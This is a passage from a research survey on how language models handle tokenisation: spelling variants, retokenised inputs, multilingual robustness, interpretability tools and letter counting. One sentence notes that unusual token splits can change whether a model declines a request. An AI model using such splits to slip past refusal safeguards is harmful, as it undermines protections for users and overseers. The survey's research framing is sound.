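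Asking for British English helps only partly. When Nayeem and Rafiei asked GPT-4o to answer encyclopedic questions in "English", their classifier labelled 79% of its answers as American. Asking for "British English" reduced this to 45%. For StableLM 2, a much smaller model, the figure fell only from 74% to 70%. The classifier uses how often an answer's short word sequences appear in British and American books. It labels every answer as one or the other, even when there are few regional features, so these percentages don't measure how many answers contain American spellings. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may follow the request more reliably.

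### When a model should notice the spelling

Ignoring spelling altogether would help a model with some tasks and make others harder. *Tokenization is Sensitive to Language Variation* tested tasks about meaning, where a model should be robust to spelling differences, and tasks about form, such as recognising an author or a dialect, where it should be sensitive to them.

The study trained about a dozen versions of BERT, a small language model that classifies text, each with a different tokeniser. The table shows how vocabulary size affected accuracy, in per cent:

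| Vocabulary size | Meaning, original text | Meaning, text with typos | Same author or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 78.5 | 71.6 | 79.2 |
| 4,000 | 80.1 | 69.8 | 81.9 |
| 32,000 | 81.7 | 68.4 | 82.7 |
| 64,000 | 81.2 | 68.3 | 82.8 |
| 128,000 | 81.4 | 67.4 | 82.7 |

The smallest vocabulary was the most robust to typos, which lowered its score by 6.9 points, compared with 14.0 for the largest. It has only 500 entries, so it cuts most words into very short pieces, and one wrong letter leaves many of them unchanged. But it also gave the worst results on recognising authors and understanding correctly spelt text. Larger vocabularies have room for less common forms. "Jumper", the British word for a sweater, became a single token only at 64,000 entries.

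The best vocabulary size also differed slightly between the two kinds of task, with average performance peaking at 32,000 entries for meaning and 64,000 for form. Models whose tokenisers split text into more tokens tended to do worse on meaning (a correlation of −0.45) and better on form (0.37). These correlations come from a small number of models with only 110 million parameters each, so they may not hold for large models. The two kinds of task also overlap, since a spelling like "cooool" can reveal a writer's feelings, and the topic of a text can help to identify its author.

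A general-purpose model should recognise "nvr" as "never" and still register that the writer left out the vowels. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (Nguyen and Rosseel, 2025) compares how people and language models judge such spellings. Both groups read pairs of tweets that differed in one spelling, such as "Not sure but nvr mind" and "Not sure but never mind". They rated how formal each tweet was and how careful its writer seemed, and estimated the writer's age. The models' ratings generally correlated strongly with the human ones, although the two sets of ratings were distributed differently. The instructions marked the word that differed and presented both versions together, so it is less clear how much a model would infer from "nvr" in an ordinary message.

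## Behaviour when the same text is cut differently

Retokenisation changes only the tokens, so it isolates their effect, which experiments on misspellings can't fully separate from the effect of the letters. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) uses the sentence opening "The river had carved a deep canyon over", in which the model can receive "river" as one token or as "riv" followed by "er". Both versions have the same characters, meaning and appropriate continuation, so any change in the model's predictions must come from the tokens.

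Cutting a token in two also makes the input longer and produces pieces that rarely or never occur together in training. An effect could therefore come from the new boundaries, the extra length or the rarity of the sequence.

Researchers usually choose the splits at random, and how they do so affects the results. Suppose a vocabulary contains "river", "riv", "er" and the single letters. It allows five ways to write "river":

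- "river"
- "riv" + "er"
- "riv" + "e" + "r"
- "r" + "i" + "v" + "er"
- "r" + "i" + "v" + "e" + "r"

A program that chose the first piece with equal probability from "river", "riv" and "r" would keep the word whole a third of the time, although that is only one of five possible splits. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this bias by weighting each first piece by the number of ways to complete the word after it. The weights here are 1, 2 and 2, so each split has a probability of one fifth.

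### How much accuracy survives

Zheng and colleagues tested three assistant models on 20 benchmarks, splitting the text either randomly or into single characters. For each model, the table shows the average percentage of its ordinary score that it kept.

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

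Finer splits generally lowered scores more, and models that scored higher with standard tokenisation also kept a larger share of their scores. Qwen in particular lost little, although its training data contained almost nothing like these inputs.

The percentages make the weaker models look more robust than they are, because guessing earns points on multiple-choice tests. On ARC-Challenge, OLMo's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 32.4% when the text was split into single characters. It kept 42% of its score, but guessing among four options would give 25% accuracy. Its margin over guessing fell from 52 points to 7.4, about 14% of the original margin.

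All three models kept more of their score on short-answer questions than on multiple-choice ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because a model writes its answer in ordinary tokens, and reading them helps it. Ghosh and Jyothi found the opposite with other benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B, random splits lowered scores by about 16% on two short-answer tasks and 9% on four multiple-choice tasks. The task therefore probably matters more than the answer format.

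### Splits that help

A fully invariant model would get the same score however the text was split, so a higher score is as much evidence against full invariance as a lower one. Zheng and colleagues looked for higher scores in Llama-3.1-8B on tasks where they expected the ordinary tokens to be inconvenient.

| Task | New split | Ordinary accuracy | New accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding words whose initials spell a given acronym | Single characters | 49.7% | 57.4% |
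| Choosing the right description of a piece of code | Single characters | 68.6% | 82.9% |
| Adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers | Groups of three digits from the right | 36.5% | 70.2% |

Splitting the text into single characters also improved letter counting by seven points, but it lowered Llama's score by 15.3 points on CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter manipulation.

The arithmetic result has a fairly clear explanation. Llama's tokeniser groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes "100", "000" and "0". The first group then gives the number of ten-thousands, but in a number one digit longer it would give the number of hundred-thousands. Grouping from the right produces "1", "000" and "000", so the last group always gives the ones, the group before it the thousands, and so on. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, had already used right-to-left grouping to improve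 the arithmetic of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they forced the grouping by inserting commas, which changed the text. Zheng and colleagues improved arithmetic without changing the text.

### Pretraining or instruction tuning?

A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through instruction tuning, which usually begins with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of instructions and good responses. Zheng and colleagues argue that robustness to unusual splits arises at this stage.

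Several models received instructions tokenised into single characters, and their output was measured by the share of its words that were among the 10,000 most common in English. For the base versions of OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1, the share was at most 32%. One base model answered a request for a recipe with "I aam glade tio hear", which has some relation to the request. The fine-tuned versions wrote much more normally, and most of the improvement came with supervised fine-tuning.

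To find out which part of this training matters, the researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. When the training data consisted of instructions and responses separated by markers, 79% of the model's output words were on the list. Without the markers, the figure was 7%. With the markers, but with the two halves of an ordinary passage as the instruction and response, it was 18%. The model apparently has to learn both where the instruction ends and that the response need not resemble it.

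Zheng and colleagues conclude that a base model recognises the words but treats them as misspellings and continues in the same style, while an assistant model has learned to respond fluently to badly written instructions. As evidence, they asked the base and assistant versions of Llama-3.1-8B to repeat unusually split words, correcting any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the assistant model 92.0%, so the base model could already recognise the words.

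The evidence that models mistake the splits for misspellings is weaker. When asked to choose between a real misspelling and a correctly spelt word in an unusual split, both versions performed close to chance, at 48.2% and 55.8%. They may have treated both words as misspelt, or they may have been bad at the task. Repeating the test with the correct words in ordinary tokens would help to distinguish these explanations. The earlier search for typo neurons also found some neurons that respond more to typos than to extra tokens, so models do not process the two identically.

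Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, looked for signs of invariance before instruction tuning. They tracked OLMo-2-7B through pretraining, using programming tasks as prompts and giving each token a 50% chance of a random new split. At each layer they calculated the displacement

x = h(retokenised) − h(canonical),

where h is the hidden state at the last position of the prompt. The average of x over many splits measures a shift that they have in common, such as a general signal that the text has unusual tokens. The variance measures how much the splits differ from one another.

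Both quantities fell considerably during pretraining but did not reach zero. The average displacement grew in the final layer, however. The model seems to have learned to bring different versions of a text closer together in most layers while keeping differences that can still affect its predictions.

The final layer's result is hard to interpret. Jain and colleagues point out that its hidden state differs from the previous layer's only by normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard size and applies learned weights to its coordinates. They measured absolute distances, which depend on the length of the vectors. Suppose training shortens a vector from 10 to 5 and its displacement from 2 to 1.5. The displacement has grown from 0.2 to 0.3 relative to the vector, even though it is shorter, so it would be larger after normalisation than it was before training. Measuring relative distances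 would show how much of the apparent convergence in the earlier layers is real.

Typos also caused a displacement that shrank through the earlier layers and grew in the last one. Pretraining may therefore make the model less sensitive to small disturbances in general.

A second experiment avoids the problem of scale. Jain and colleagues gave OLMo-2-7B a passage in unusual tokens, followed by the same passage in ordinary tokens, and told it that the two were identical. The average surprisal of the second copy was about 0.06 nats (natural-log units) per token, compared with 2.5 without the first copy, so the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 8% to 94%. The benefit of the first copy increased during pretraining, so the model was learning to connect the pieces with whole tokens before any instruction tuning. However, it could do this from spelling alone, without understanding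 the passage.

To measure behaviour, Jain and colleagues introduced a score called pass@retok(k). It estimates the probability that at least one of k random splits of a prompt leads to a correct answer. The model always chooses its most probable next token, so any variation in its answers comes from the input. If c of n tested splits succeed on a problem, then

pass@retok(k) = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

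where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k splits from n. With two successes in ten splits, the score is 0.2 for k = 1 and about 0.53 for k = 3. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, OLMo-2-7B's pass@retok rose gradually during pretraining and then jumped after supervised fine-tuning. The jump may not show that instruction tuning produces invariance, because pass@retok also measures general ability, and the model's score with ordinary tokens and randomly sampled answers jumped at the same stage. A perfectly invariant model would either solve a problem with every split or fail with every split, so its score would be the same for every k, the number of splits tried. A score that rises with k is therefore a sign of sensitivity to how the text is split.

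On HumanEval, typos gave higher scores than retokenisation. Jain and colleagues suggest this is because typos produce more varied answers, but typos also gave higher scores at k = 1, where there is only one answer and variety can't help. Typos seem to have done less damage, perhaps because the researchers put them only in the written description of each task, not in the code.

The two studies are compatible if reading unusual tokens and responding well to them are separate abilities. Pretraining appears to provide most of the reading ability, since base models can repeat the words and use a retokenised passage to predict the same passage in its usual tokenisation. Supervised fine-tuning makes that ability much more useful by teaching the model to answer an instruction without imitating its apparent style. Neither study shows that fine-tuning makes the internal representations of different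 splits more alike.

### Small effects with large exceptions

Benchmark averages can hide large effects of individual splits. Wolf and colleagues measured these effects in the base version of OLMo-2-7B. They took twenty sentence openings, each with a target continuation, and tried every possible way of cutting a single token in two, which gave 526 splits. For each one, they calculated the change in the target's negative log-likelihood:

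Δ = −log P(target | split prompt) + log P(target | ordinary prompt).

A positive Δ means the split made the target less probable. The median was only +0.11 nats, a fall in probability of about 10%, and 39.2% of the splits made the target more probable. But cutting "river" into "riv" and "er" raised the negative log-likelihood by 4.02 nats, making the target about 56 times less probable. Among the harmful splits, the worst tenth caused a third of the total increase.

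The failure with "river" may resemble the earlier case of "advance" + "d", since "er" can end many words. However, Wolf and colleagues found no simple way to predict which splits do harm. Differences between sentences explained 18% of the variation in Δ. Adding seven properties of each split, including the frequency of the pieces and where the cut fell, raised this only to 21%.

When up to twenty splits were applied in succession to sixteen of the sentences, the target became less probable on average in all sixteen, but at very different rates. In nine sentences, later splits tended to lower its probability more than earlier ones. In four they tended to lower it less, and in three there was no clear trend. The effect also varied with the type of text. The median effect of a single split was +0.13 nats in Wikipedia prose and +0.29 in Python code.

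Instruction tuning did not consistently reduce this sensitivity in three model families. The overall size of the effects stayed the same in OLMo 2, grew in Olmo 3 and shrank in Tulu 3. Supervised fine-tuning mainly changed which positions were sensitive. About 10% of the base model's pattern remained in Olmo 3, and between 30% and 44% in OLMo 2 and Tulu 3. This is further evidence that an assistant model can answer fluently without responding more consistently to different splits of the same text.

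### What training rewards

Ordinary training does not directly teach a model to treat all splits of a word alike, because the training text almost never contains more than one split of the same word in the same context. A model could predict that text perfectly and still respond arbitrarily to "riv" + "er". Any invariance has to come from what the model learns about word fragments elsewhere, such as the ability to recover words from their letters, which Yang and colleagues studied.

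Training on varied splits is an obvious remedy, and Wolf and colleagues prove that its effect depends on where the variation occurs. If a coin flip determines whether a target appears as "river" or "riv" + "er", the model has to predict the coin flip as well as the word. As in the experiments with twin tokens, even a perfect model then has an extra loss, here −log 0.5, or about 0.69 nats.

In general, let q be the distribution from which the training procedure draws a tokenisation t of a text x, and let H(q) be the entropy, or average uncertainty, of that choice. Then

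average loss on t ≥ average loss on x + average H(q).

Retokenising the target therefore raises the lowest loss a model can reach. It also changes which model is best, because the ideal model has to reproduce the random splits in its output.

Retokenising the prompt has neither effect. The model receives the result of the coin flip and doesn't have to predict it. The coin flip also contains no information about the continuation, so for every tokenisation t of a prompt x, the true probabilities satisfy

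P(continuation | t) = P(continuation | x).

If a model is trained on prompts split in different ways while the continuation keeps its ordinary tokens, the lowest possible loss is the same as in ordinary training. An ideal model's predictions for ordinary prompts do not change, and it must now make the same predictions for every other split of the same text, which ordinary training does not require. The proof concerns the best possible model, so it does not guarantee that a real model with limited data will keep all its accuracy.

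The distinction between reading and writing also appears in ordinary models. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) found that the canonical tokenisation accounts for nearly all the probability a model gives to a text. Models can read many other splits but are very unlikely to write them. *Say Anything but This* (2026) describes an error that can result when they do, the "phantom edit", in which a model asked to replace a word produces different tokens that decode to exactly the same text.

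Exposure to varied splits can make a model much more robust. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on word puzzles. Its accuracy fell by 29.8% on random splits after training on ordinary tokens, but stayed almost constant after training on varied splits. Ten retokenised examples in the prompt also helped a larger Llama model without any training. On the same puzzles, unusual tokens lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points after these examples, compared with 11.5 points after ordinary ones. The benefit was small on general benchmarks, so the puzzles may be an especially favourable case because they depend on the letters inside words.

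### Differences between languages

Most of these results come from English. Ghosh and Jyothi tested assistant models in 27 languages on six tasks and found large differences. The average relative losses, including the Llama figure for random splits given earlier, were:

| Model | Random splits | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

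Gemma was the most robust to random splits and Qwen to splits into single characters, so the ranking of models depends on the type of split. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models were more robust. On a multilingual reading task, random splits reduced performance by 14.6% in the model with 4 billion parameters and by 10.8% in the one with 14 billion.

To see whether longer inputs were causing the losses, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated a test of school science questions using only splits that were at most 5% longer than the original. The table shows accuracy in eight of the languages:

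| Language | Ordinary tokens | Other splits | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 88.0% | 87.9% | −0.1% |
| Chinese | 86.9% | 86.7% | −0.2% |
| French | 80.9% | 81.3% | +0.5% |
| German | 83.0% | 81.5% | −1.8% |
| Hindi | 66.9% | 62.5% | −6.6% |
| Arabic | 78.3% | 73.0% | −6.8% |
| Basque | 45.6% | 41.1% | −9.9% |
| Hungarian | 78.9% | 71.1% | −9.9% |

Extra length can't explain losses as large as those in Hungarian and Arabic. With ordinary tokens, the model answered Hungarian questions nearly as well as French ones, so poor knowledge of Hungarian isn't enough to explain the loss there either. Differences of about a point mean little with 1,000 questions per language. The test controlled only the number of tokens, so the splits may have altered more of the words in some languages than in others.

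Ghosh and Jyothi link sensitivity to retokenisation with fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word. If a tokeniser has few whole words for a language, the model gets less training on them. Within English and Chinese, questions with more fragmented words were clearly more likely to be answered wrongly after retokenisation. The relationship was very weak in Basque and Italian, the only other languages for which they report it. They acknowledge that they did not separate fragmentation from other possible causes, such as the amount of training text in each language.

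A model can look robust to different tokenisations because its tokeniser already fragments the text so heavily that few alternatives remain. Qwen's tokeniser cuts Gujarati almost into single characters, which leaves about 13 valid tokenisations for a typical sentence, while Gemma's allows roughly 10⁶⁰. On the science questions, random splits lowered Qwen's accuracy in Gujarati by 1.7 points and Gemma's by 4.2. Qwen's smaller loss may only reflect its lack of alternative splits, so Ghosh and Jyothi excluded Gujarati and several similar languages from their main comparison.

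The pattern also depends on what researchers measure. When Ghosh and Jyothi used the models' final hidden states to match sentences with their translations, widely used European languages had the highest accuracy with ordinary tokens but also lost the most accuracy when the text was split differently. Chinese, Japanese and Korean were generally more stable, and Thai was the most sensitive. A model can therefore answer questions reliably in a language even if its internal representations of that language depend heavily on how the text is split.

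Unusual splits can also change whether a model declines a request, which Ghosh and Jyothi note that researchers had demonstrated only in English.

Fine-tuning on English questions also raised accuracy in the other languages, but it hardly changed their sensitivity to how the text was split. Ghosh and Jyothi trained Qwen3-8B on 30 copies of each question with varied splits. Average accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with ordinary tokens and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random splits. The relative loss from random splits was then about 8.6%, almost unchanged. When the 30 copies were identical and used ordinary tokens, the relative loss grew to 9.4%. The varied splits therefore prevented the model's dependence on its usual tokens from growing, but did not reduce it.

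## What this implies about token-level reasoning

Fairly strong evidence suggests that knowing which tokens went into a model is not enough to tell how the model treats them. People still often explain a model's behaviour by its tokens, saying that it stumbles over "JOHN" because capitals produce unusual tokens, or that it miscounts the letters in "strawberry" because it receives "str", "aw" and "berry". How a model treats its tokens is a separate question from how well it handles letters. A model that works mostly with whole words may handle letters badly. This was true of many models until about 2024 and is still true of small ones, but larger and newer models now do most simple letter tasks well.

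### From different tokens to similar treatment

The argument about explanation has three steps:

1. Variants of a word reach the model as different tokens, sometimes with none in common.
2. The model often treats the variants alike.
3. The treatment must therefore depend on something the variants share, and that something is not a token.

The tokeniser guarantees step 1. Rabe and colleagues count 11 separate entries for "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary, and the inflected forms of the German word "hoch" ("high") use 19 different tokens, not counting variants with capitals or spaces. Step 2 rests on results such as those on MMLU-Pro, where accuracy barely changed when the questions were in capitals.

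The token numbers of "John" and "JOHN" are not enough to predict whether a model treats the two words alike, because that depends on what the model learned about them. The tokens do determine the answer of a given model that always picks its most probable next token, since it gives the same answer whenever it gets the same tokens.

Tokenisation still matters, because some splits, such as "riv" and "er" for "river", can change a model's predictions a great deal even though the text is identical. An adequate explanation has to cover both why variants usually get similar treatment and why these exceptions occur.

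In the experiment with artificial twin tokens, skills that the model learned on one copy of each token carried over to the other. This is evidence against a possible objection to step 3, that a model might have learned a separate route for each variant and the routes happen to end in the same answer. If the routes were separate, training on one copy would not have improved the model's performance on the other.

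### Could a table of synonyms do the same?

A more serious objection is that the similarity between variants lies entirely in the embeddings. Training gives "now" and "Now" similar vectors, just as it does with "sofa" and "couch". If so, the model would need only a table that assigns similar vectors to tokens with similar uses, and the later layers would not have to recognise words.

When each variant is a single token, as with the six common forms of "John" in GPT-2, similar embeddings may explain most of the similar treatment. But the token number only selects a row of the embedding matrix, and the later layers respond to the values that training put in that row. So even in these cases, token numbers alone don't explain why the model treats the variants similarly.

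The embedding table alone can't identify a word that the tokeniser has split. If "cats" becomes "ca" and "ts", neither piece has the vector for "cats", so the model has to combine them to recognise the word. The most direct evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who blocked attention among the separate letters of "France". The model could no longer reliably name the capital, even though every embedding stayed the same, so it can't have been relying on the embeddings alone.

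Models probably store some frequent token sequences as units, but a lookup table of sequences can't fully explain how they recognise words. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a single long word appears as over 200 token sequences in their sample of training text, so a table covering 10,000 such words would need about two million entries. It would also have no entry for splits that never occurred in training, many of which models recognise.

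This reply doesn't fully cover letter case, because the experiments on how models assemble tokens into words mostly kept the characters fixed. For capitals, the evidence against a lookup table comes more from behaviour. Models answer questions written in capitals nearly as well as ordinary ones, even though capitals split many of the words into several tokens.

### Consequences for interpretability tools

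Many tools for studying models compare token IDs, so they miss matches between variants of a word. A search for later occurrences of " apple" finds only one of the 11 variants in GPT-4's vocabulary. The standard score for induction heads also misses these matches, so a low score does not show that a head fails to match variants.

Comparing decoded text, ignoring case and leading spaces, would find more matches than comparing token IDs. When a word is split into several tokens, the last token is usually the position to compare.

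Lists of a model's top predictions can mislead in a similar way. A common method, the logit lens, takes a hidden state from the middle of the network and applies the model's final step to it, which gives a probability for every token as if the network had ended there. Suppose the result at some layer is:

| Written form | John | Mary |
|---|---|---|
| Capitalised, with a leading space | 0.15 | 0.20 |
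| Capitalised, no space | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| All capitals, with a leading space | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Total | 0.30 | 0.23 |

The top token is " Mary", but John is the more probable name because its probability is split across several variants. Adding up the probabilities of each name's variants before ranking the names, as projected perplexity does, puts John first. This works less well for variants whose first token is only a fragment of the name, because a probability of 0.1 for "J" could belong to "JOHN", "JAMES" or "JANE".

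Grouping variants can also hide what a researcher is looking for, so which tokens to treat as the same depends on the question. A study of when a model writes in capitals needs separate figures for each variant, and adding "US" to "us" would combine two different words.

The same caution applies to probes and sparse autoencoder features. A detector built from ordinary text to recognise a particular name may not respond to that name in capitals, and the only way to find out is to test it on the variants.

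### How letters get into token vectors

Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) found that probes could detect letters in token embeddings, generally better in larger models. They also investigated where this information comes from.

A word's grammatical category gives a little information about its spelling. About 85% of English adverbs contain a "y", compared with 12% of words overall, so a probe that recognises adverbs can often guess whether that letter is present. But probes given only grammatical categories reached an F1 score of 61, far below the 94 for probes given GPT-J's embeddings.

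Models also appear to learn spelling from varied tokenisation. Kaushal and Mahowald trained simple word vectors on text with some words randomly retokenised. Retokenising 5% of the words raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, but retokenising half lowered it to 62.3, probably because each token then had too few examples. The effect is small, but it suggests that the many forms of a word help the model learn its spelling, even though they make training less efficient.

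In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) found that models rely on a token's embedding for its first letter and increasingly on higher layers for later letters. A token's full spelling is therefore not available when the token enters the model.

### The upper-case test of 2024

Lee and Lim (2024) took a much more pessimistic view in *Language Models Don't Learn the Physical Manifestation of Language*. Their benchmark, H-Test, has ten tasks that people find easy once they see or hear the words. In the upper-case task, sentences in group A contain one capital letter, as in "owl calculates in The hall adventurously", and sentences in group B contain none. The model gets 50 labelled examples and has to classify a new sentence.

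Six leading models of the time scored between 45.5% and 55.5% on H-Test, where guessing gives 50%. People scored 100%. Asking models to reason step by step generally lowered their scores, and training GPT-3.5 on 1,000 examples of each task did not help. Lee and Lim concluded that models trained only on text lack something that people get from their senses.

Results from newer models soon weakened that conclusion. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus averaged about 75% over the ten tasks, which Lee and Lim could not explain. Both models accept images, but adding vision to an open model did not produce a similar gain. The column headings in their comparison seem to be out of order, but matching the scores to the paper's main results gives 84.5% on the upper-case task for GPT-4o and 68.5% for Claude 3 Opus.

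The test also requires the model to work out what separates the groups, as well as notice capitals. When Dillitzer and colleagues asked directly for the focus of a sentence that was lower-case except for one capitalised word, even Qwen2.5-7B, a small model released in 2024, usually named that word. The early failures on H-Test may therefore have had as much to do with finding the rule as with detecting the letters.

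### Letter counting in small open models

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, 2026) examined what happens inside models that fail to count letters. They tested 12 open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 families, half of them instruction-tuned. A typical prompt was "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and the model had to give the count without first writing out any reasoning. The correct answers to the 10,000 prompts were split evenly among 1, 2 and 3.

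The base models scored close to 33%, the rate expected from guessing, and the instruction-tuned models scored about 40%. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", and Llama spread its answers almost evenly whatever the word was, which suggests that most of the models were not really counting. Models with 7 to 9 billion parameters did no better than those with 2 to 3 billion.

The researchers then trained a linear probe for each letter to read the correct count from the hidden states. No word in the probe's training data appeared in its test. For Qwen2.5-3B, they compared three positions:

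| Where the probe reads | What it predicts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Individual tokens | Count within the token | Above 90% in the early layers |
| Last token of the word | Count in the whole word | Above 80% |
| Last token of the prompt | Count in the whole word | Below 80% |

The probe at the end of the word exceeded 80% in most layers of every model. It could also recover the correct count when the model then gave the wrong one.

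To find where the count goes missing, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts that the models had answered incorrectly. At each layer they calculated

gap = P(the model's final answer) − P(the correct answer).

The gap widened most at the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the MLP in the second-to-last layer added about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads added 9, and its MLP added 8. In Llama-3.2-3B, the last MLP added about 7.5 points, which was almost all of the effect. The researchers conclude that the models work out the answer and that late components then suppress it in favour of a default such as "1".

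Activation patching gave this some support. One attention head in Qwen's last layer made the correct answer less likely when its output from an undamaged prompt was patched in, with an effect of 10% to 15%. The patching revealed no head that specialised in carrying letter information from the word to the end of the prompt, and many heads each seemed to carry a little of it.

### Lost or unused?

When the model answers incorrectly, the count may still be in its hidden states but go unused, or it may be lost before the model produces the answer. Datta and colleagues argue that it is unused, but their evidence is consistent with both explanations.

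The logit-lens result partly follows from the choice of prompts. In every prompt examined, the model's final output gave the wrong answer a higher probability than the right one, so the gap between them had to be positive at the end. In early layers the logit lens often gives every digit a probability near zero, so the gap is near zero there too. The gap would therefore have to widen somewhere even if the model had never represented the right count. A stronger test would be to remove the last MLP and see whether correct answers appear.

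A probe can succeed by using clues that correlate with the answer. A word with three of the same letter is usually long, so a probe that detects only length will beat guessing. Datta and colleagues ran no further controls because they kept training and test words separate, which prevents a probe from memorising answers but not from using such clues.

Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, tested 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They compared each probe with predictors that used only simple facts about the word, such as its length and which letters it contains. In their first version of the counting task, the probe beat these predictors in only 2 of the 16 models. Word length alone predicted the right count 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer.

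They then rebuilt the task so that length, repeated letters and the choice of letter revealed almost nothing about the count. The probe beat the simple predictors in all 16 models when the prompt contained no worked examples, and in 14 when it contained three, by up to 26 points. So models represent something about letter counts, though Datta and colleagues' figure of 80% probably overstates how much.

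With three examples in the prompt, the probe was about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers on the rebuilt counting tasks, and the gap was similar at every model size. This gap is perhaps the best available estimate of the unused information, but it is a generous one because the probe learned from hundreds of labelled words, while the models had only three.

Acharya and colleagues also distinguished what a model stores with a word from what it produces when asked about it. They probed the word's tokens in a neutral sentence, 'The word "cat" appears in this sentence', and compared them with the point where the model must answer a question about the word. All the models stored information about a word's first, last and most frequent letters, and about 70% of it was already in the embedding. This seems to conflict with Hiraoka and Inui's finding that later letters depend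 on higher layers. One possible reason is that a test word could end in the same token as a training word, so a probe could learn that "ing" ends in "g" without using stored spelling information.

Asking the question added further information in the second half of the network, and this addition grew with model size. For a word's last letter, the probe's margin over the simple predictors was:

| Model | At the word, no question | At the answer, after the question |
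|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 31 points | 26 points |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 34 points | 43 points |

In the small model, probes can read less information at the answer than at the word, so some seems to have been lost. In the large model, they can read more at the answer. The large model may have combined information from several tokens, computed something new or put the information in a form that is easier for a probe to read. Acharya and colleagues did not intervene in the models, so they can't distinguish these possibilities.

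*The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) tested interventions, mainly on questions about how many times an animal or object appears in a passage. In Qwen3-8B, a probe could read the count almost perfectly, but the direction that encoded it was nearly perpendicular to the output embeddings of the digits. Retraining only those nine output embeddings raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among digits, but accuracy was 0% when it could write freely. Training small additions to the attention layers instead brought free-writing accuracy to 83.1%, in a mixture of tasks that included letter counting.

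Retraining the output embeddings is very close to training another probe, since both fit a linear readout to the final hidden state. It confirms that the count can be read from that state, but not that the model was about to use it. Changing the attention layers gives better evidence that the failure can be repaired, although the extra training may also have improved the counting itself. Letter counting may also fail for a different reason than other counting. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) found that models with different training gave different wrong totals for identical lists.

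Together, these results suggest that small models lose some of the information between processing the word and producing the answer, and don't use some of what remains. The evidence that the last layers actively suppress information is weaker.

### Putting the spelling into the embedding

If models learn spelling slowly and indirectly, one remedy is to supply it. Rabe and colleagues' spelling bee embeddings combine each token's usual vector with vectors for its characters:

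e(t) = ½ [ e_tok(t) + (1/α) Σᵢ R(b(cᵢ), i) ]

Here e_tok(t) is the ordinary embedding, cᵢ is the token's i-th byte (one byte per letter in English), and b(cᵢ) is a learned vector for that byte. R rotates this vector by an amount that depends on the position i, so "tac" and "cat" give different sums. The sum covers up to 16 bytes, and α keeps the two halves at about the same size. The method needs only 256 new vectors, one for each possible byte, and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

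In this design, "JOHN" and "john" share none of the new vectors at first, because upper-case and lower-case letters are different bytes. But if training makes the vectors for "J" and "j" similar, that helps with every word containing a "j", so the model can learn 26 pairs of letters instead of thousands of pairs of words. Rabe and colleagues did not test whether their models treat case variants more alike.

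In models of about 40 to 800 million parameters, adding the new embeddings improved text prediction as much as about 8% more computation would. The models with and without the embeddings were trained on the same text in the same order, and the improvement stayed fairly steady as the models grew. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 12.6% to 27.4% on counting letters and from 10.3% to 16.2% on naming the letter at a given position. Both versions scored 0% on reversing a word, typically writing it forwards, so information about a word's letters is evidently not enough for a model to rearrange them.

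Further runs with the largest model cast doubt on why general prediction improved:

| Version | Test loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 2.912 |
| Spelling bee embeddings | 2.897 |
| Same, without letter positions | 2.899 |
| Same, but with another token's spelling | 2.901 |
| Same, with the first letter only | 2.907 |
| Spelling alone, no token embedding | 2.915 |

Giving each token the spelling of another token chosen at random kept nearly three quarters of the improvement (0.011 out of 0.015). Most of the gain in prediction therefore doesn't seem to require correct spelling, though the differences are small. The gain in letter counting presumably does, but Rabe and colleagues report only the test loss for the version with random spellings. In the last row, a model with no separate vector for each token did almost as well as the ordinary one, with 17% fewer parameters.

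### Letter tasks in larger and newer models

A score of 33% on letter counting partly reflects the test. Always answering "1" scores a third when the answers are balanced among 1, 2 and 3, but much higher on ordinary words, where most letters occur once. This may explain why Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, scored 72% in Uzan and Pinter's *CharBench* (2025). GPT-4o scored 89% there without special prompting, so 33% does not represent the state of the art.

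GPT-4o was much worse at locating letters, with about 64% accuracy in finding a letter's first or last occurrence in a word. Its accuracy had little relation to the number of tokens in the word, but it made more mistakes when the letter was inside a long token. This is roughly what one would expect if the model encodes which letters a token contains more reliably than their order.

Written reasoning offers a way around the problem, because the model can spell a word out and then work with the separate letters. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *SubTokenTest*, compared models with and without it on practical tasks. The table shows the share of answers that were exactly right:

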